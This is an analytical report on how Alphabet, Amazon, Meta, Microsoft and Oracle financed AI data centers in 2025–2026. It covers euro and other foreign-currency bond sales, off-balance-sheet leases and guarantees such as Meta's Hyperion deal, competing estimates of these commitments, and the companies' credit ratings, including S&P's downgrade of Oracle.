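| Euro coupon | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Dollar cost after the swap | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Coupon on a dollar bond | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Result | No saving | Saves 0.2 points | Loses 0.2 points |

Hedging costs include the bank's fee and the cross-currency basis, an extra margin that depends on how many people want to swap euros for dollars. Hedging costs of 0.1 points would halve the saving in the middle column.

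ING's *Why eurozone capital markets offer an advantage to tech firms* (October 2025) found that American companies could save money by borrowing in euros, even after hedging, because spreads had become more favorable in euros than in dollars and the cross-currency basis was small. Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026) instead attributes the savings to the difference in interest rates, which a currency swap cancels out.

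Borrowing in other currencies may not always save money. In the same Morningstar article, Sven Wagner of the Swiss fund manager Swisscanto says Amazon's first Swiss franc bonds had spreads clearly above those on its dollar bonds. If Amazon had swapped those francs into dollars, it would probably have paid more than on an ordinary dollar bond.

Meta might have saved a little by swapping its euro debt into dollars. Its 2031 euro bond had a spread of 1.03 points over the euro swap rate, and its 2031 dollar bond paid 0.65 points more than Microsoft's new five-year bond. If Microsoft's spread over Treasuries was about half a point, Meta's was about 1.15 points, so a swap would have saved it about 0.1 points. The saving could be somewhat larger because dollar swap rates are usually below Treasury yields, but still far less than 1.55 points.

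A company can also skip the swap and accept the currency risk. On each €1 billion, Meta's lower coupon saves about $17 million a year, or roughly $74 million by early 2031. If the euro rises from $1.12 to $1.20 by then, Meta would need another $80 million to repay the €1 billion, which is more than it saved. But its European sales would also be worth more in dollars, so a company with enough euro income can bear this risk.

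Alphabet and Amazon seem to have mostly kept the money in the currency they raised, judging by what Giulio Baratta of BNP Paribas, another bank that arranged their sales, told Bahceli. They pay less interest that way but give up some of the gain they would otherwise make if the euro rose.

### The main sales of 2025 and 2026

| Date | Borrower and amount | Details |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Alphabet, €6.75 billion | Its first euro bonds, due 2029 to 2054 |
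| November 2025 | Alphabet, €6.5 billion | Raised its 2025 euro total to €13.25 billion |
| February 2026 | Alphabet, about $11.5 billion in sterling and Swiss francs | Included a 100-year bond and a record 3 billion francs |
| March 2026 | Amazon, €14.5 billion | Eight parts; the largest euro corporate bond sale ever |
| May 2026 | Alphabet, €9 billion | Six parts |
| May 2026 | Amazon, Swiss francs | Its first in francs, for 3 to 25 years |
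| June 2026 | Amazon, C$14 billion | A Canadian record, worth about $10 billion |
| September 2026 | Amazon, £4.25 billion | 3 to 19 years; final orders 2.5 times the amount sold |
| 2 November 2026 | Alphabet, €6 billion | Seven parts, 2 to 19 years; orders just over €17 billion |
| 4 November 2026 | Meta, €9 billion | Six parts, due 2031 to 2065; orders of €53 billion |

Alphabet also sold bonds in yen and Canadian dollars, setting records in both currencies, according to Bahceli. These and any smaller foreign sales appear to have raised roughly $14 billion, based on subtracting the February and May sales in the table from the amount in Alphabet's filing. Amazon broke the Canadian-dollar record in June.

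Amazon raised a record sum in euros in March as part of a two-day sale of dollar and euro bonds worth $53.8 billion, which beat the $49 billion record that the phone company Verizon had held since 2013. Investors ordered $158 billion of bonds across both currencies, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026). About $126 billion of that was for the dollar bonds, which leaves about $32 billion for the euro bonds, or 1.9 times the amount sold. Demand was stronger for the dollar bonds, with orders at 3.4 times the amount sold. Bank of America's lower count of dollar orders raises the euro ratio to 2.4, still well below the dollar ratio.

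In November, investors placed €53 billion of orders for Meta's bonds, beating the previous record for a European corporate bond sale, €31 billion for the brewer AB InBev in 2016. Meta attracted them by offering much higher yields than Alphabet had two days earlier. Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, finds that Meta's spreads were 1.39 to 1.50 times as wide as Alphabet's on bonds of similar maturity. For example, Meta's 2038 bond yielded 5.426%, while Alphabet's 2039 bond yielded 4.894%. On the €1.75 billion that Meta borrowed until 2038, that difference is about €9 million a year.

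Strong demand let Meta's banks cut the spreads on the shortest and longest bonds by about 37 basis points during the sale. The 2065 bond still priced at 333 basis points over the euro swap rate.

### Alphabet's 100-year bond

Alphabet's February sale included £1 billion of bonds that it doesn't have to repay until 2126. No technology company had sold a 100-year bond in decades, according to Gerut.

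The repayment hardly matters to the price. At an interest rate of 6%, £1,000 due in 100 years is worth this much today:

1,000/1.06¹⁰⁰ ≈ £2.95

Interest payments make up nearly all of the bond's value, and those in the first 40 years make up about 90% of it. A 100-year bond is therefore more like a 40-year bond than it sounds. If yields rise from 6% to 6.2%, a £1,000 bond with a 6% coupon loses about £32 if it has 100 years left and £27 if it has 30.

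The likely buyers, life insurers and pension funds, still need Alphabet to remain healthy for several decades.

### Did Big Tech out-borrow France?

In July, Dina reported that the five companies were "on track to out-borrow France" in European credit markets. The claim seems to come from a Morgan Stanley forecast, which Bahceli reported on 1 June. The bank expected the hyperscalers to borrow around €50 billion in the euro market in 2026. This could help the United States overtake France as the market's largest source of corporate debt.

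Morgan Stanley was therefore comparing all American companies, not just five technology companies, with all French companies. Its forecast didn't cover the French government's debt. Bahceli's wording doesn't make clear whether the ranking is by annual debt sales or total debt outstanding.

The five companies account for a small part of US companies' euro bonds. US companies' share of Morningstar's euro corporate bond index rose from 19.58% at the start of the year to 20.12%. The hyperscalers made up 1.2% of a similar index in August, according to Karoui (2026) in *The Credit Market Lens*, published by the fund manager PIMCO.

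The French government's 2026 budget deficit is about 5% of the country's economic output, according to a Reuters analysis on Euronext. France's economy produces about €3 trillion a year, so the deficit alone requires about €150 billion of new borrowing, three times Morgan Stanley's forecast for the hyperscalers. The government also has to replace old bonds as they come due.

Even the €50 billion forecast may be too high. The four 2026 euro sales in the table total €38.5 billion, so the companies would need to sell another €11.5 billion by the end of December to reach it.

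### Effects on European borrowers

These sales could make borrowing more expensive for European companies. If an insurer can buy a highly rated Alphabet bond at a generous spread, it may ask a French or German company to pay more. Ted Pick, Morgan Stanley's chief executive, has warned that good companies outside AI could struggle to compete for money, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

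Four European Central Bank (ECB) staff members looked for signs of this in August. In *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026), they found that spreads on the hyperscalers' euro bonds had risen while other companies' spreads had stayed stable. Orders for hyperscaler bonds had weakened slightly since mid-year, but orders for euro-area companies' bonds remained strong.

Some European companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same days as the hyperscalers. This may have inflated the order figures, because a company that waits for a quiet day gets more orders. But waiting a few days does little harm, and the stable spreads are good evidence that European companies weren't paying much more to borrow.

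Trade in September was similar. In the week after US Labor Day, American companies sold just over €9 billion of euro bonds and received orders for about three times that amount, according to GlobalCapital's *Don't fear the Reverse Yankees* (2026). "Reverse Yankees" are bonds that American companies sell in foreign currencies. European companies sold €6.95 billion and received orders for 3.4 times that amount.

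Karoui's comparison of Amazon's and Alphabet's bonds helps explain why Europe has coped better than the US. From March to early August, spreads on the companies' euro bonds held up better than those on their dollar bonds of similar length. Doubts about a company should affect both, since it is equally likely to default on either, so the most likely reason for the difference is that the companies had sold far more debt in dollars. By early August, the hyperscalers made up nearly 5% of the dollar index, about four times their share of the euro index.

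The companies account for a much larger share of new euro bonds than of existing ones. Duquerroy and colleagues put their share of new bonds from non-financial companies at just under 10%, and their outstanding euro debt at about €40 billion in August. Alphabet and Meta then added €15 billion in three days in November, an increase of more than a third. The ECB staff's findings don't cover that period, so they don't show whether the market absorbed those bonds as easily as earlier ones.

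Governments may face more direct competition from Big Tech than euro-area companies do, because governments sell many very long bonds and those companies seldom do. More than half of Meta's €9 billion in bonds is due in 2038 or later. Alphabet's 19-year bond yielded 5.29%, or 1.7 percentage points more than a German government bond, according to Global Times. That is a lot of extra income for a pension fund to earn from a company with a high credit rating.

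Martin (2026) warns in *How AI giants could raise the cost of borrowing in Europe* that this competition comes at a bad time for France, Germany and Italy, whose finances are already tight. In August, though, Duquerroy and colleagues saw no sign that the hyperscalers had pushed up long-term interest rates in the euro area.

### What European investors gain

GlobalCapital argues that the foreign borrowers are making the European market deeper. Europe has spent years trying to build a bond market that can compete with the American one, and some of the world's largest companies now want to use it. Duquerroy and colleagues agree that the hyperscalers add higher-rated bonds and technology bonds, both of which were scarce in the euro market. Most euro-area companies are rated between BBB and A, while most hyperscalers are rated higher. Technology companies' weight in euro bond indexes is about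 a third of their weight in American ones.

The hyperscalers' euro bonds seem to diversify the holdings of an investor who owns mainly the debt of European banks, utilities and carmakers. Nicolas Forest of the fund manager Candriam told Bahceli that he was buying them to add technology to his holdings. The benefit is smaller for a pension fund that already owns a lot of American technology shares.

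European savers are lending more to these companies. Hyperscaler bonds accounted for 15% of the increase in euro-area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026, and pension funds and insurers were keen buyers. Duquerroy and colleagues caution that the bonds' high ratings may rest on assumptions about AI revenue that prove wrong.

The exposure is greater in smaller markets. After one round of bond sales, Alphabet was the fourth-largest borrower in a leading index of sterling corporate bonds, Bahceli reports. In Switzerland, Alphabet and Amazon make up about 3.5% of the corporate bond index, roughly three times the combined share of all five hyperscalers in the euro index.

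## Leases, joint ventures and guarantees outside reported debt

A bond counts as debt from the day the company receives the money. The hyperscalers have also signed leases, purchase orders and guarantees that commit them to much larger payments in later years, and most of these don't count as debt yet. Estimates of these commitments range from $822 billion to more than $3 trillion.

### What counts as debt

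Under US accounting rules, a company generally records a liability once it has received something it hasn't fully paid for. A borrower already has the lender's cash, so it records the whole loan at once. A company that orders $10 billion of servers for delivery next year has received nothing, so the order stays off its balance sheet until the servers arrive. If the order is large and binding, the company describes it in the explanatory notes to its accounts.

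Some purchase contracts are take-or-pay, which means the buyer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it needs it. They are common in the power industry. A company that signs one for ten years of electricity has to keep paying for the minimum even if half its servers sit idle. These contracts are also disclosed in the notes to the financial statements rather than reported as debt, because the power company hasn't delivered the electricity yet.

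A guarantee commits a company to pay only if something goes wrong, such as a tenant missing its rent or a building selling for less than expected. In *Data Centers*, the Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) explains that companies in recent data center deals record a guarantee of a building's value only if they think they will probably have to pay.

### One lease from signature to first use

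A tenant records a lease on its balance sheet when it gets the use of the building, which can be years after signing. In a hypothetical example, a company signs a 15-year lease in January 2026 on a data center that the landlord has not yet built. The building opens in January 2028, and from then on the company pays $100 million in rent at the end of each year.

| Date | What has happened | In the notes, as a lease not yet begun | On the balance sheet |
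|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | The company signs | $1.5 billion | 0 |
| January 2028 | The building opens | 0 | $1.04 billion |
| January 2029 | The company has paid one year's rent | 0 | $0.99 billion |
| January 2043 | The company has paid all the rent | 0 | 0 |

The amount shrinks by almost a third when the building opens because accountants discount future rent. At 5% a year, the sum is:

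100/1.05 + 100/1.05² + … + 100/1.05¹⁵ ≈ $1,038 million

In January 2026, three years before the first payment, the same rent is worth about $940 million. The $1.5 billion in the notes is about 60% more.

During the two years of construction, the lease does not appear on the tenant's balance sheet. But the landlord has probably borrowed to pay for the building, so the debt is on its books from the start. Its lenders agreed to the loan because the tenant had signed the lease.

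### Who owns Hyperion, and who lends to it

Meta began building Hyperion, a data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024. The first 2.06 gigawatts should open in 2029, and the site could grow to 5 gigawatts. In October 2025, Meta sold 80% of Hyperion to the private credit firm Blue Owl for $2.5 billion and kept the other 20%. Their joint venture, Beignet, then sold a $27.3 billion bond, the largest single investment-grade bond ever issued in the US. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) uses the deal as its main example of how data center debt moves off the hyperscalers' balance sheets.

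| Who put in the money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | $27.3 billion | 90% |
| Blue Owl | $2.5 billion | 8% |
| Meta | about $0.6 billion | 2% |

The figure for Meta is the value of its 20% stake at the price Blue Owl paid. Lenders supplied nearly all of the $27 billion, though news reports sometimes describe the whole amount as Blue Owl's investment. The fund manager PIMCO bought almost $18 billion of the bonds. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025). Together, the two firms lent more than three-quarters of the money.

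The bonds pay 6.58% a year, and Beignet repays them gradually until 2049. S&P rated them A+, one notch below Meta itself. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed the money directly at a rate about 1.2 percentage points lower, saving $5.7 billion over the life of the bonds. Meta pays the extra interest through its rent.

Meta seems to have paid more than it had to. The bonds' price rose 10% after the sale, which lowered their yield to 5.68% and earned PIMCO a profit of about $2 billion. But the deal was new and complicated then, and the bonds were harder to resell than Meta's own bonds because the main bond indexes exclude them.

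### The lease and the guarantee

Meta is Hyperion's only tenant. It has signed five consecutive four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049, and can give up some or all of the campus when each one ends. A generation of chips stays useful for about four years, so Meta can reconsider how much space it needs when it would be replacing the equipment anyway.

Few lenders would put up money until 2049 on the strength of a four-year lease. Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee, a promise that the building will be worth at least a set amount if Meta leaves. Its departure triggers a sale, and Meta owes:

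payment = guaranteed minimum − sale price, or nothing if the sale price is higher

The contract sets the minimum high enough to pay off the bonds. According to MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge*, the guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. It therefore applies on every date when Meta could decline to renew, from 2033 to 2045.

Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when Beignet still owes $25 billion and the guaranteed minimum is also $25 billion (both numbers are invented):

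| Sale price | Meta pays | Lenders receive | Left for Beignet's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0 | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion | 0 |
| $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | 0 |

The lenders get their money back in all three cases, as long as Meta can pay. Blue Owl and Meta lose their whole investment in two of them, because they put in only a tenth of the cost.

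Meta also bears construction risks. It covers costs above 105% of the budget, according to the investor findvalue23, in *Study*. It has to start paying rent on 1 June 2029 even if the building is late, though it gets credits back over time. Beignet's lenders have no legal claim on Meta's other assets beyond what Meta owes under these contracts, but the contracts leave them with little risk besides Meta's ability to pay.

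### Why so little of it appears on Meta's balance sheet

Data center tenants used to sign leases for 10 to 15 years and usually recorded likely renewals too. Meta has to record only the first four-year lease unless it is likely enough to renew, a threshold Van Nieuwerburgh puts at about 70%. It also doesn't have to record the guarantee unless it will probably have to pay, so it can treat both renewing and leaving as too uncertain to record.

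Meta's rent has to cover at least Beignet's debt payments, which would be about $2.5 billion a year if the $27.3 billion is repaid at 6.58% in equal installments over 20 years. When the building opens in 2029, four years of that rent would be worth about $8.5 billion, and all 20 years would be worth the full $27.3 billion. Splitting the 20 years into five four-year leases would therefore keep roughly $19 billion off Meta's balance sheet.

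Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a form of regulatory arbitrage, because one of the two liabilities is certain to arise. "Certain" is slightly too strong, because Meta owes nothing if it leaves and the building sells for more than the minimum, as in the first row of the table. But a building is likely to sell for a high price when demand for AI is strong, which is when Meta is least likely to leave.

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta would pay billions of dollars in extra interest for this because investors value it like a software company, and keeping data centers and debt off its balance sheet protects its credit rating and share price. The argument depends on shareholders not adding the obligations back themselves, which professional investors can easily do.

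Meta can also leave every four years, an option an ordinary bond wouldn't give it. But the guarantee makes leaving expensive if the building has lost much of its value, so the option is worth least when AI demand is weak. This makes Van Nieuwerburgh's explanation more convincing.

### Private credit and securitization

Hyperion is one example of a data center financed outside the hyperscalers' own bond sales. Private credit funds lend directly to companies and projects, using money from insurers, pension funds and wealthy individuals. They often accept complicated contracts that would be hard to sell to the public. About $200 billion to $250 billion of private credit was in data centers by March 2026, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, and the five largest lenders control 60% to 70% of the private credit market.

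In August 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that outside debt for hyperscalers' computing from 2025 to 2028 would include $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from securitization. The bond forecast already looks much too low, since the hyperscalers sold almost $200 billion of their own bonds in just over six months of 2026. Private credit may still reach $800 billion.

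In a securitization, the owner of buildings or equipment transfers them to a separate company, which sells bonds and repays them from the rent. The company usually divides the bonds into slices, called tranches, and repays the safest slice first. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone used a similar structure to raise about $35 billion for chips that Anthropic leases, according to Chicago Booth.

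Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* gives the terms:

| Slice | Amount | Return to lenders | Protection from Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasuries | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, agreed to cover losses on the first two slices, A1 and A2, up to a reported $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted before any of the debt was repaid and the equipment sold for $15 billion, all of that money would go to the A1 and A2 lenders. Broadcom would pay them the other $15 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would lose all of their $4.5 billion.

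Lenders want this kind of protection because chips lose value quickly, making them poor collateral. Separately from the Anthropic deal, specialist computing companies have still borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets, according to Chicago Booth. Nvidia has agreed to buy any data center capacity that one of these companies, CoreWeave, can't sell. The $6.3 billion agreement runs through early 2032.

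### The totals side by side

The published estimates cover different contracts and sometimes different companies:

| Estimate | Amount | Companies | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIMCO | $822 billion | Hyperscalers | Leases not yet begun | Spring 2026 |
| Nikkei | $1.65 trillion | The five | Leases, and orders for chips and servers | July 2026 |
| Bloomberg | Over $3 trillion | The five | Future spending on data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years | October 2026 |
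| Federal Reserve | Over $3 trillion | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Broadcom and Nvidia | Leases not yet begun, take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | June 2026 |

PIMCO's figure comes from the companies' quarterly reports and is up from $675 billion at the end of February. Moody's counted $662 billion at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), and more than $820 billion by July. The figures are so close that the two firms are almost certainly counting the same leases. Ma also reports a Moody's total of $1.2 trillion and describes all of it as off the balance sheet, but that total probably includes leases that have begun, because Moody's earlier total of $969 billion did.

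Nikkei's $1.65 trillion total also includes orders for chips and servers, which come to roughly $830 billion if Nikkei counts leases the way PIMCO does. Nikkei found that the total had grown eightfold in four years, so it started at about $200 billion. Meta accounts for about $420 billion and Oracle for $273.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, and other US tech giants are hiding $1.65 trillion* (2026). Oracle's amount is more than twice its bonds and loans, and it grew about 30-fold in the same four years, mostly through data center leases.

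Nikkei compares its $1.65 trillion with $1.35 trillion on the five companies' balance sheets. The $1.35 trillion is nearly twice FactSet's count of their debt, probably because Nikkei included most of their liabilities, such as unpaid bills to suppliers. Meta's figures also suggest this. TechSpot describes Meta's $420 billion as nearly three times what the company reported, which suggests about $145 billion on its balance sheet, but Meta had only about $87 billion of bonds and operating leases in March.

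The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports Bloomberg's count, which covers the same five companies as Nikkei's but is nearly twice as large. The companies signed new contracts between the two counts, but Bloomberg's broader scope, which includes energy and some spending unrelated to AI, probably explains more of the gap.

The Federal Reserve published its figure in November, in the first edition of its *Financial Stability Report* to have a section on data center borrowing. The Fed found more than $1 trillion of leases that hadn't begun and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Fed's total is close to Bloomberg's partly by coincidence, because it includes two chip companies and its data end several months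 earlier.

A total that includes the chip companies could count some equipment twice. If Amazon orders $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders $3 billion of parts to make them, the two commitments add up to $13 billion, even though Amazon will pay only $10 billion for the chips.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described the $3 trillion as a "potential maximum nominal value". It is nominal because the Fed didn't discount payments due many years from now, and a maximum because it counts guarantees in full. For example, Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, but it pays only if a tenant becomes insolvent or defaults, and the maximum falls over 20 years. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' accounts and found that guarantees for other companies made up only about 4% of it.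 Most of the rest was the companies' own leases and orders.

The Bank of England's estimate is higher still, at just over $4 trillion, but it includes ordinary debt as well as commitments, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

### Why the totals can't go on top of the $350 billion

Adding one of these totals to the $350 billion from July would give a meaningless result, because the $350 billion is an increase over five years and the other figures are totals on one date. The $350 billion also probably includes leases that have already begun. When a building opens, its lease moves from PIMCO's list into that kind of reported debt, so adding an older count of leases to a newer count of debt would include some buildings twice.

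Purchase orders cause another kind of double counting. Suppose Amazon orders $10 billion of servers and sells $10 billion of bonds to pay for them. Adding the order to the bonds gives $20 billion, but Amazon will owe only the $10 billion in bonds once it has paid for the servers.

The totals also overlap with one another. PIMCO's $822 billion is mostly inside the other three, and Nikkei's orders are probably inside Bloomberg's count.

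### Is the debt hidden?

The companies disclose the $1.65 trillion in footnotes, and the analysts behind these totals found most of the numbers in public accounts, so "hidden" is the wrong word for the amounts. In its headline, TechSpot accuses the companies of "hiding" the sum, and its article calls the sum undisclosed before explaining that it appears in footnotes. Nikkei itself noted that the practice is legal.

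"Debt" is also the wrong word for much of the total. A company that has ordered $10 billion of chips will get chips it can use or perhaps sell, while one that has borrowed $10 billion has to pay it back even if it has wasted the money.

Moody's calls the hyperscalers' leases "debt-equivalent", but S&P was more lenient with Hyperion. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that S&P left both the later leases and the guarantee out of Meta's adjusted debt.

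The omitted leases are large even after discounting. If PIMCO's $822 billion consisted of leases like the invented one above, their present value would be about $515 billion, compared with about $434 billion for the five companies' bonds and loans in the spring.

It is much harder to find out who would lose money if something went wrong. For instance, Beignet doesn't have to file annual accounts with the SEC, even though it owes more than many large listed companies. Barr warned that this kind of opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because investors who can't tell where the losses are may sell everything that looks similar.

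### Who loses if demand falls or chips age early

The September 2026 draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* concludes that these structures "transform rather than eliminate risk". If demand for AI falls, a hyperscaler has to keep paying rent until its lease ends. After that, the landlord and its lenders bear the loss, unless a guarantee shifts it back to the tenant, as at Hyperion.

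Hyperscalers own many of their data centers, so in a downturn they would probably move work into those and give up rented ones first. Several companies might do this at once, which would lower the price of empty data centers. Meta would then owe the most under its guarantee, and its lenders would be relying on its credit, when its own AI business was doing badly.

If chips become outdated sooner than expected, the loss would fall mostly on whoever owns them. Hyperion's $30 billion budget appears to cover only the buildings and power supply, which would cost about $27 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $13 million per megawatt. By the same estimates, the computing equipment would cost about $58 billion more. If Meta buys that equipment, as hyperscalers usually do, Meta takes the loss when better chips come out. In the Anthropic deal, by contrast, a fall in the chips' value could cost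 Broadcom and the B lenders billions of dollars if Anthropic defaulted.

New chips could also make a building less valuable. A standard rack of servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, and a modern AI rack can draw more than 100. A building without enough power or cooling for the next generation of chips may need an expensive refit, and its lenders might still be waiting for repayment 15 years later. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in chip leasing, where some chips lose value faster than their leases run. It also finds that long bonds like Hyperion's have reduced the risk of many data center loans coming due at around the same time.

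High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold most of the riskier data center debt, according to Lichtenberg. The largest US banks also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in the buildout. Their likely losses are far smaller than that, because the total includes big technology companies and electric utilities, which would survive an AI downturn much more easily than a developer with one tenant.

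Data center investors have reasons to worry less. In March 2026, vacancies were at a record low, and developers generally had a tenant before they started building. If one tenant left, others were waiting for space. Pension funds that lend without borrowing much can also keep their loans through a few bad years.

But a waiting list would help lenders least if AI demand collapsed, which is the case that worries them most. If Meta left Hyperion for that reason, the other companies that might rent two gigawatts in rural Louisiana would also have too much space.

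## Credit ratings and the capacity to repay

Hyperion's lenders, like the owners of Meta's ordinary bonds, are relying on Meta's ability to pay. Lenders judge that ability mainly by comparing a company's debt with its earnings. By that test, all of the five companies except Oracle can easily repay their debts.

### Debt, earnings and interest

The usual measure of earnings is EBITDA, which stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. It is roughly what a business makes before it pays for its loans, taxes and equipment. Lenders use it in two ratios:

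leverage = debt ÷ EBITDA

interest cover = EBITDA ÷ yearly interest

A company with $40 billion of debt and $20 billion of annual EBITDA has leverage of 2, meaning its debt equals two years of EBITDA. If it pays $2 billion a year in interest, its interest cover is 10.

Lenders also look at a company's net debt, which is its debt minus its cash and securities, and at how soon the debt falls due. A profitable company can still fail if it has to repay a large bond in a month when nobody will lend. This risk was small for Amazon in March 2026, when it had $2.8 billion of debt due within a year and $104.7 billion of cash.

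The table below uses operating cash flow instead of EBITDA. The December debt figures are estimates that add the bonds each company has sold to an earlier balance. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Debt, spring 2026 | Debt, early December 2026 | Yearly operating cash flow | Debt ÷ cash flow | Cash flow ÷ interest at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 43 | 68 | 183 | 0.4 | 54 |
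| Alphabet | 80 | 135 | 180 | 0.8 | 27 |
| Meta | 59 | 109 | 130 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Amazon | 123 | 170 | 168 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Oracle | 130 | 140 | 32 | 4.4 | 5 |

Oracle's cash flow is also an estimate, equal to its $55.7 billion of capital spending in the year to May minus the $23.6 billion free cash flow deficit forecast in IFR. The last column assumes 5% annual interest on all the debt, which is more than the companies pay on their older bonds.

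The results are close to published ratios based on EBITDA. In *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, Ranganathan puts Oracle's leverage at about 4.3 and that of the other four companies below 1.

### What the 2026 borrowing adds to interest

The five companies paid just over $10 billion in interest in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2019. The $194 billion of bonds they sold from January to early July 2026 will add about $10.7 billion a year at an average rate of 5.5%, roughly doubling their annual interest.

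They have since sold about $110 billion more in bonds, which adds nearly $6 billion a year in interest. That brings the annual total to about $26 billion, or perhaps a little less, because some of the new bonds replaced old ones and the euro bonds pay lower rates.

Twenty-six billion dollars is under 4% of the five companies' combined operating cash flow, and they spend that much on data centers and equipment about every 12 days. Even if they had to refinance all their debt at 5.5%, interest would take about 5% of that cash flow.

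Oracle accounts for a large part of the bill. In November it sold $10 billion of notes, with coupons from 7% on the three-year notes to 8.65% on the 20-year ones, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). Interest on the notes is $777 million a year, an average rate of almost 7.8%. If Oracle paid that rate on all its debt, its cash flow would be only about three times its interest.

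### The ratings of the five

S&P's ratings put the companies in nearly the same order as the table of ratios:

| Company | S&P rating | Steps above junk |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | 10 |
| Alphabet | AA+ | 9 |
| Amazon | AA | 8 |
| Meta | AA- | 7 |
| Oracle | BBB- | 1 |

The first four ratings come from *Who is paying for AI?* (Bahure, 2026). *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) gives the same ratings for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in July. S&P has since changed its outlook on Meta's rating to negative.

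FactSet thought in July that downgrades of the top four were unlikely in the short to medium term. Their net debt was well below the 1 to 1.5 times EBITDA at which agencies typically lower ratings like theirs. In May, S&P estimated that Alphabet could add $180 billion of net debt before reaching its downgrade threshold, according to The Stack. Alphabet has borrowed heavily but has probably used little of that room, because it has also sold shares, and borrowed money held as cash doesn't raise net debt.

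Microsoft sold none of the $194 billion of bonds that analysts had counted by July. It had less need to sell bonds because its business brought in the most cash and it relied more on finance leases, which are also borrowing. When it sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its debt rose by more than half but came to less than five months of operating cash flow.

Three of the companies sold five-year dollar bonds within a week of one another, which makes it easy to see what a high rating is worth:

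| Company | Date of sale | Coupon | Yearly interest on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 29 October | 5.20% | $52 million |
| Oracle | 2 November | 7.45% | $74.5 million |
| Meta | 3 November | 5.85% | $58.5 million |

### Why S&P downgraded Oracle

Oracle's credit was weakening before the AI boom. *Oracle sells US$15bil of debt, drawing two credit rating cuts* (The Star, 2021) reports that Fitch and Moody's downgraded the company in March 2021 after it sold $15 billion of bonds. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that Oracle's free cash flow turned negative in 2025 for the first time since 1992.

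S&P downgraded Oracle on 9 July 2026, mainly because of its cash flow. Oracle had said it would spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the year to May 2027, while S&P had expected $60 billion. S&P now forecasts a free cash flow deficit of nearly $42 billion for that year, up from $24 billion, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

S&P's earlier forecasts had also been too low. In July 2025, it expected Oracle to spend nearly $27 billion in the year to May 2026, but Oracle spent $55.7 billion. That was $5.7 billion more than Oracle itself had planned (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). In its July 2026 report, S&P admitted it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required".

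S&P also thinks Oracle is moving into a riskier business, renting out computing power. Oracle's database software brings in steady income because companies seldom change it. Renting out computing power brought in 27% of Oracle's revenue in the last financial year, and S&P expects that share to reach almost 60% by the year to May 2028. Oracle has to spend heavily before it earns this income, and S&P expects growing competition from companies such as SpaceX. In a downturn, Amazon or Microsoft could use spare capacity for their own services, but Oracle depends more on outside customers.

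The most important of those customers is OpenAI. Oracle had $638 billion of contracted future revenue in May, and S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for about half of it. OpenAI loses money and needs to keep raising more from investors. If it couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe rent on the data centers it had leased for OpenAI's work.

Even if OpenAI paid every bill, Oracle would still owe rent on its data centers after its customers' contracts ended. Its leases run for 15 to 19 years, but its customers sign up for five years at most, according to S&P analyst Andrew Chang, who told Ranganathan that this was an "absolutely key risk". Oracle has signed about $260 billion of leases that hadn't begun by May. If they run for 17 years on average and customers commit to the first five, about $184 billion of the rent falls due after those commitments end.

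### How close Oracle is to another downgrade

News reports in July put Oracle's debt at about 2.5 times its sales, or 1.9 times without leases. S&P pays more attention to leverage, the ratio of debt to EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), because much of the money from sales goes on wages and other costs. By S&P's method, Oracle's leverage was 3.6 in May, and Chang expects it to peak at 4.4 over the following two financial years. S&P could downgrade Oracle again if leverage stays above 4.5. If EBITDA were only about 2% lower than S&P expects, leverage would exceed that limit.

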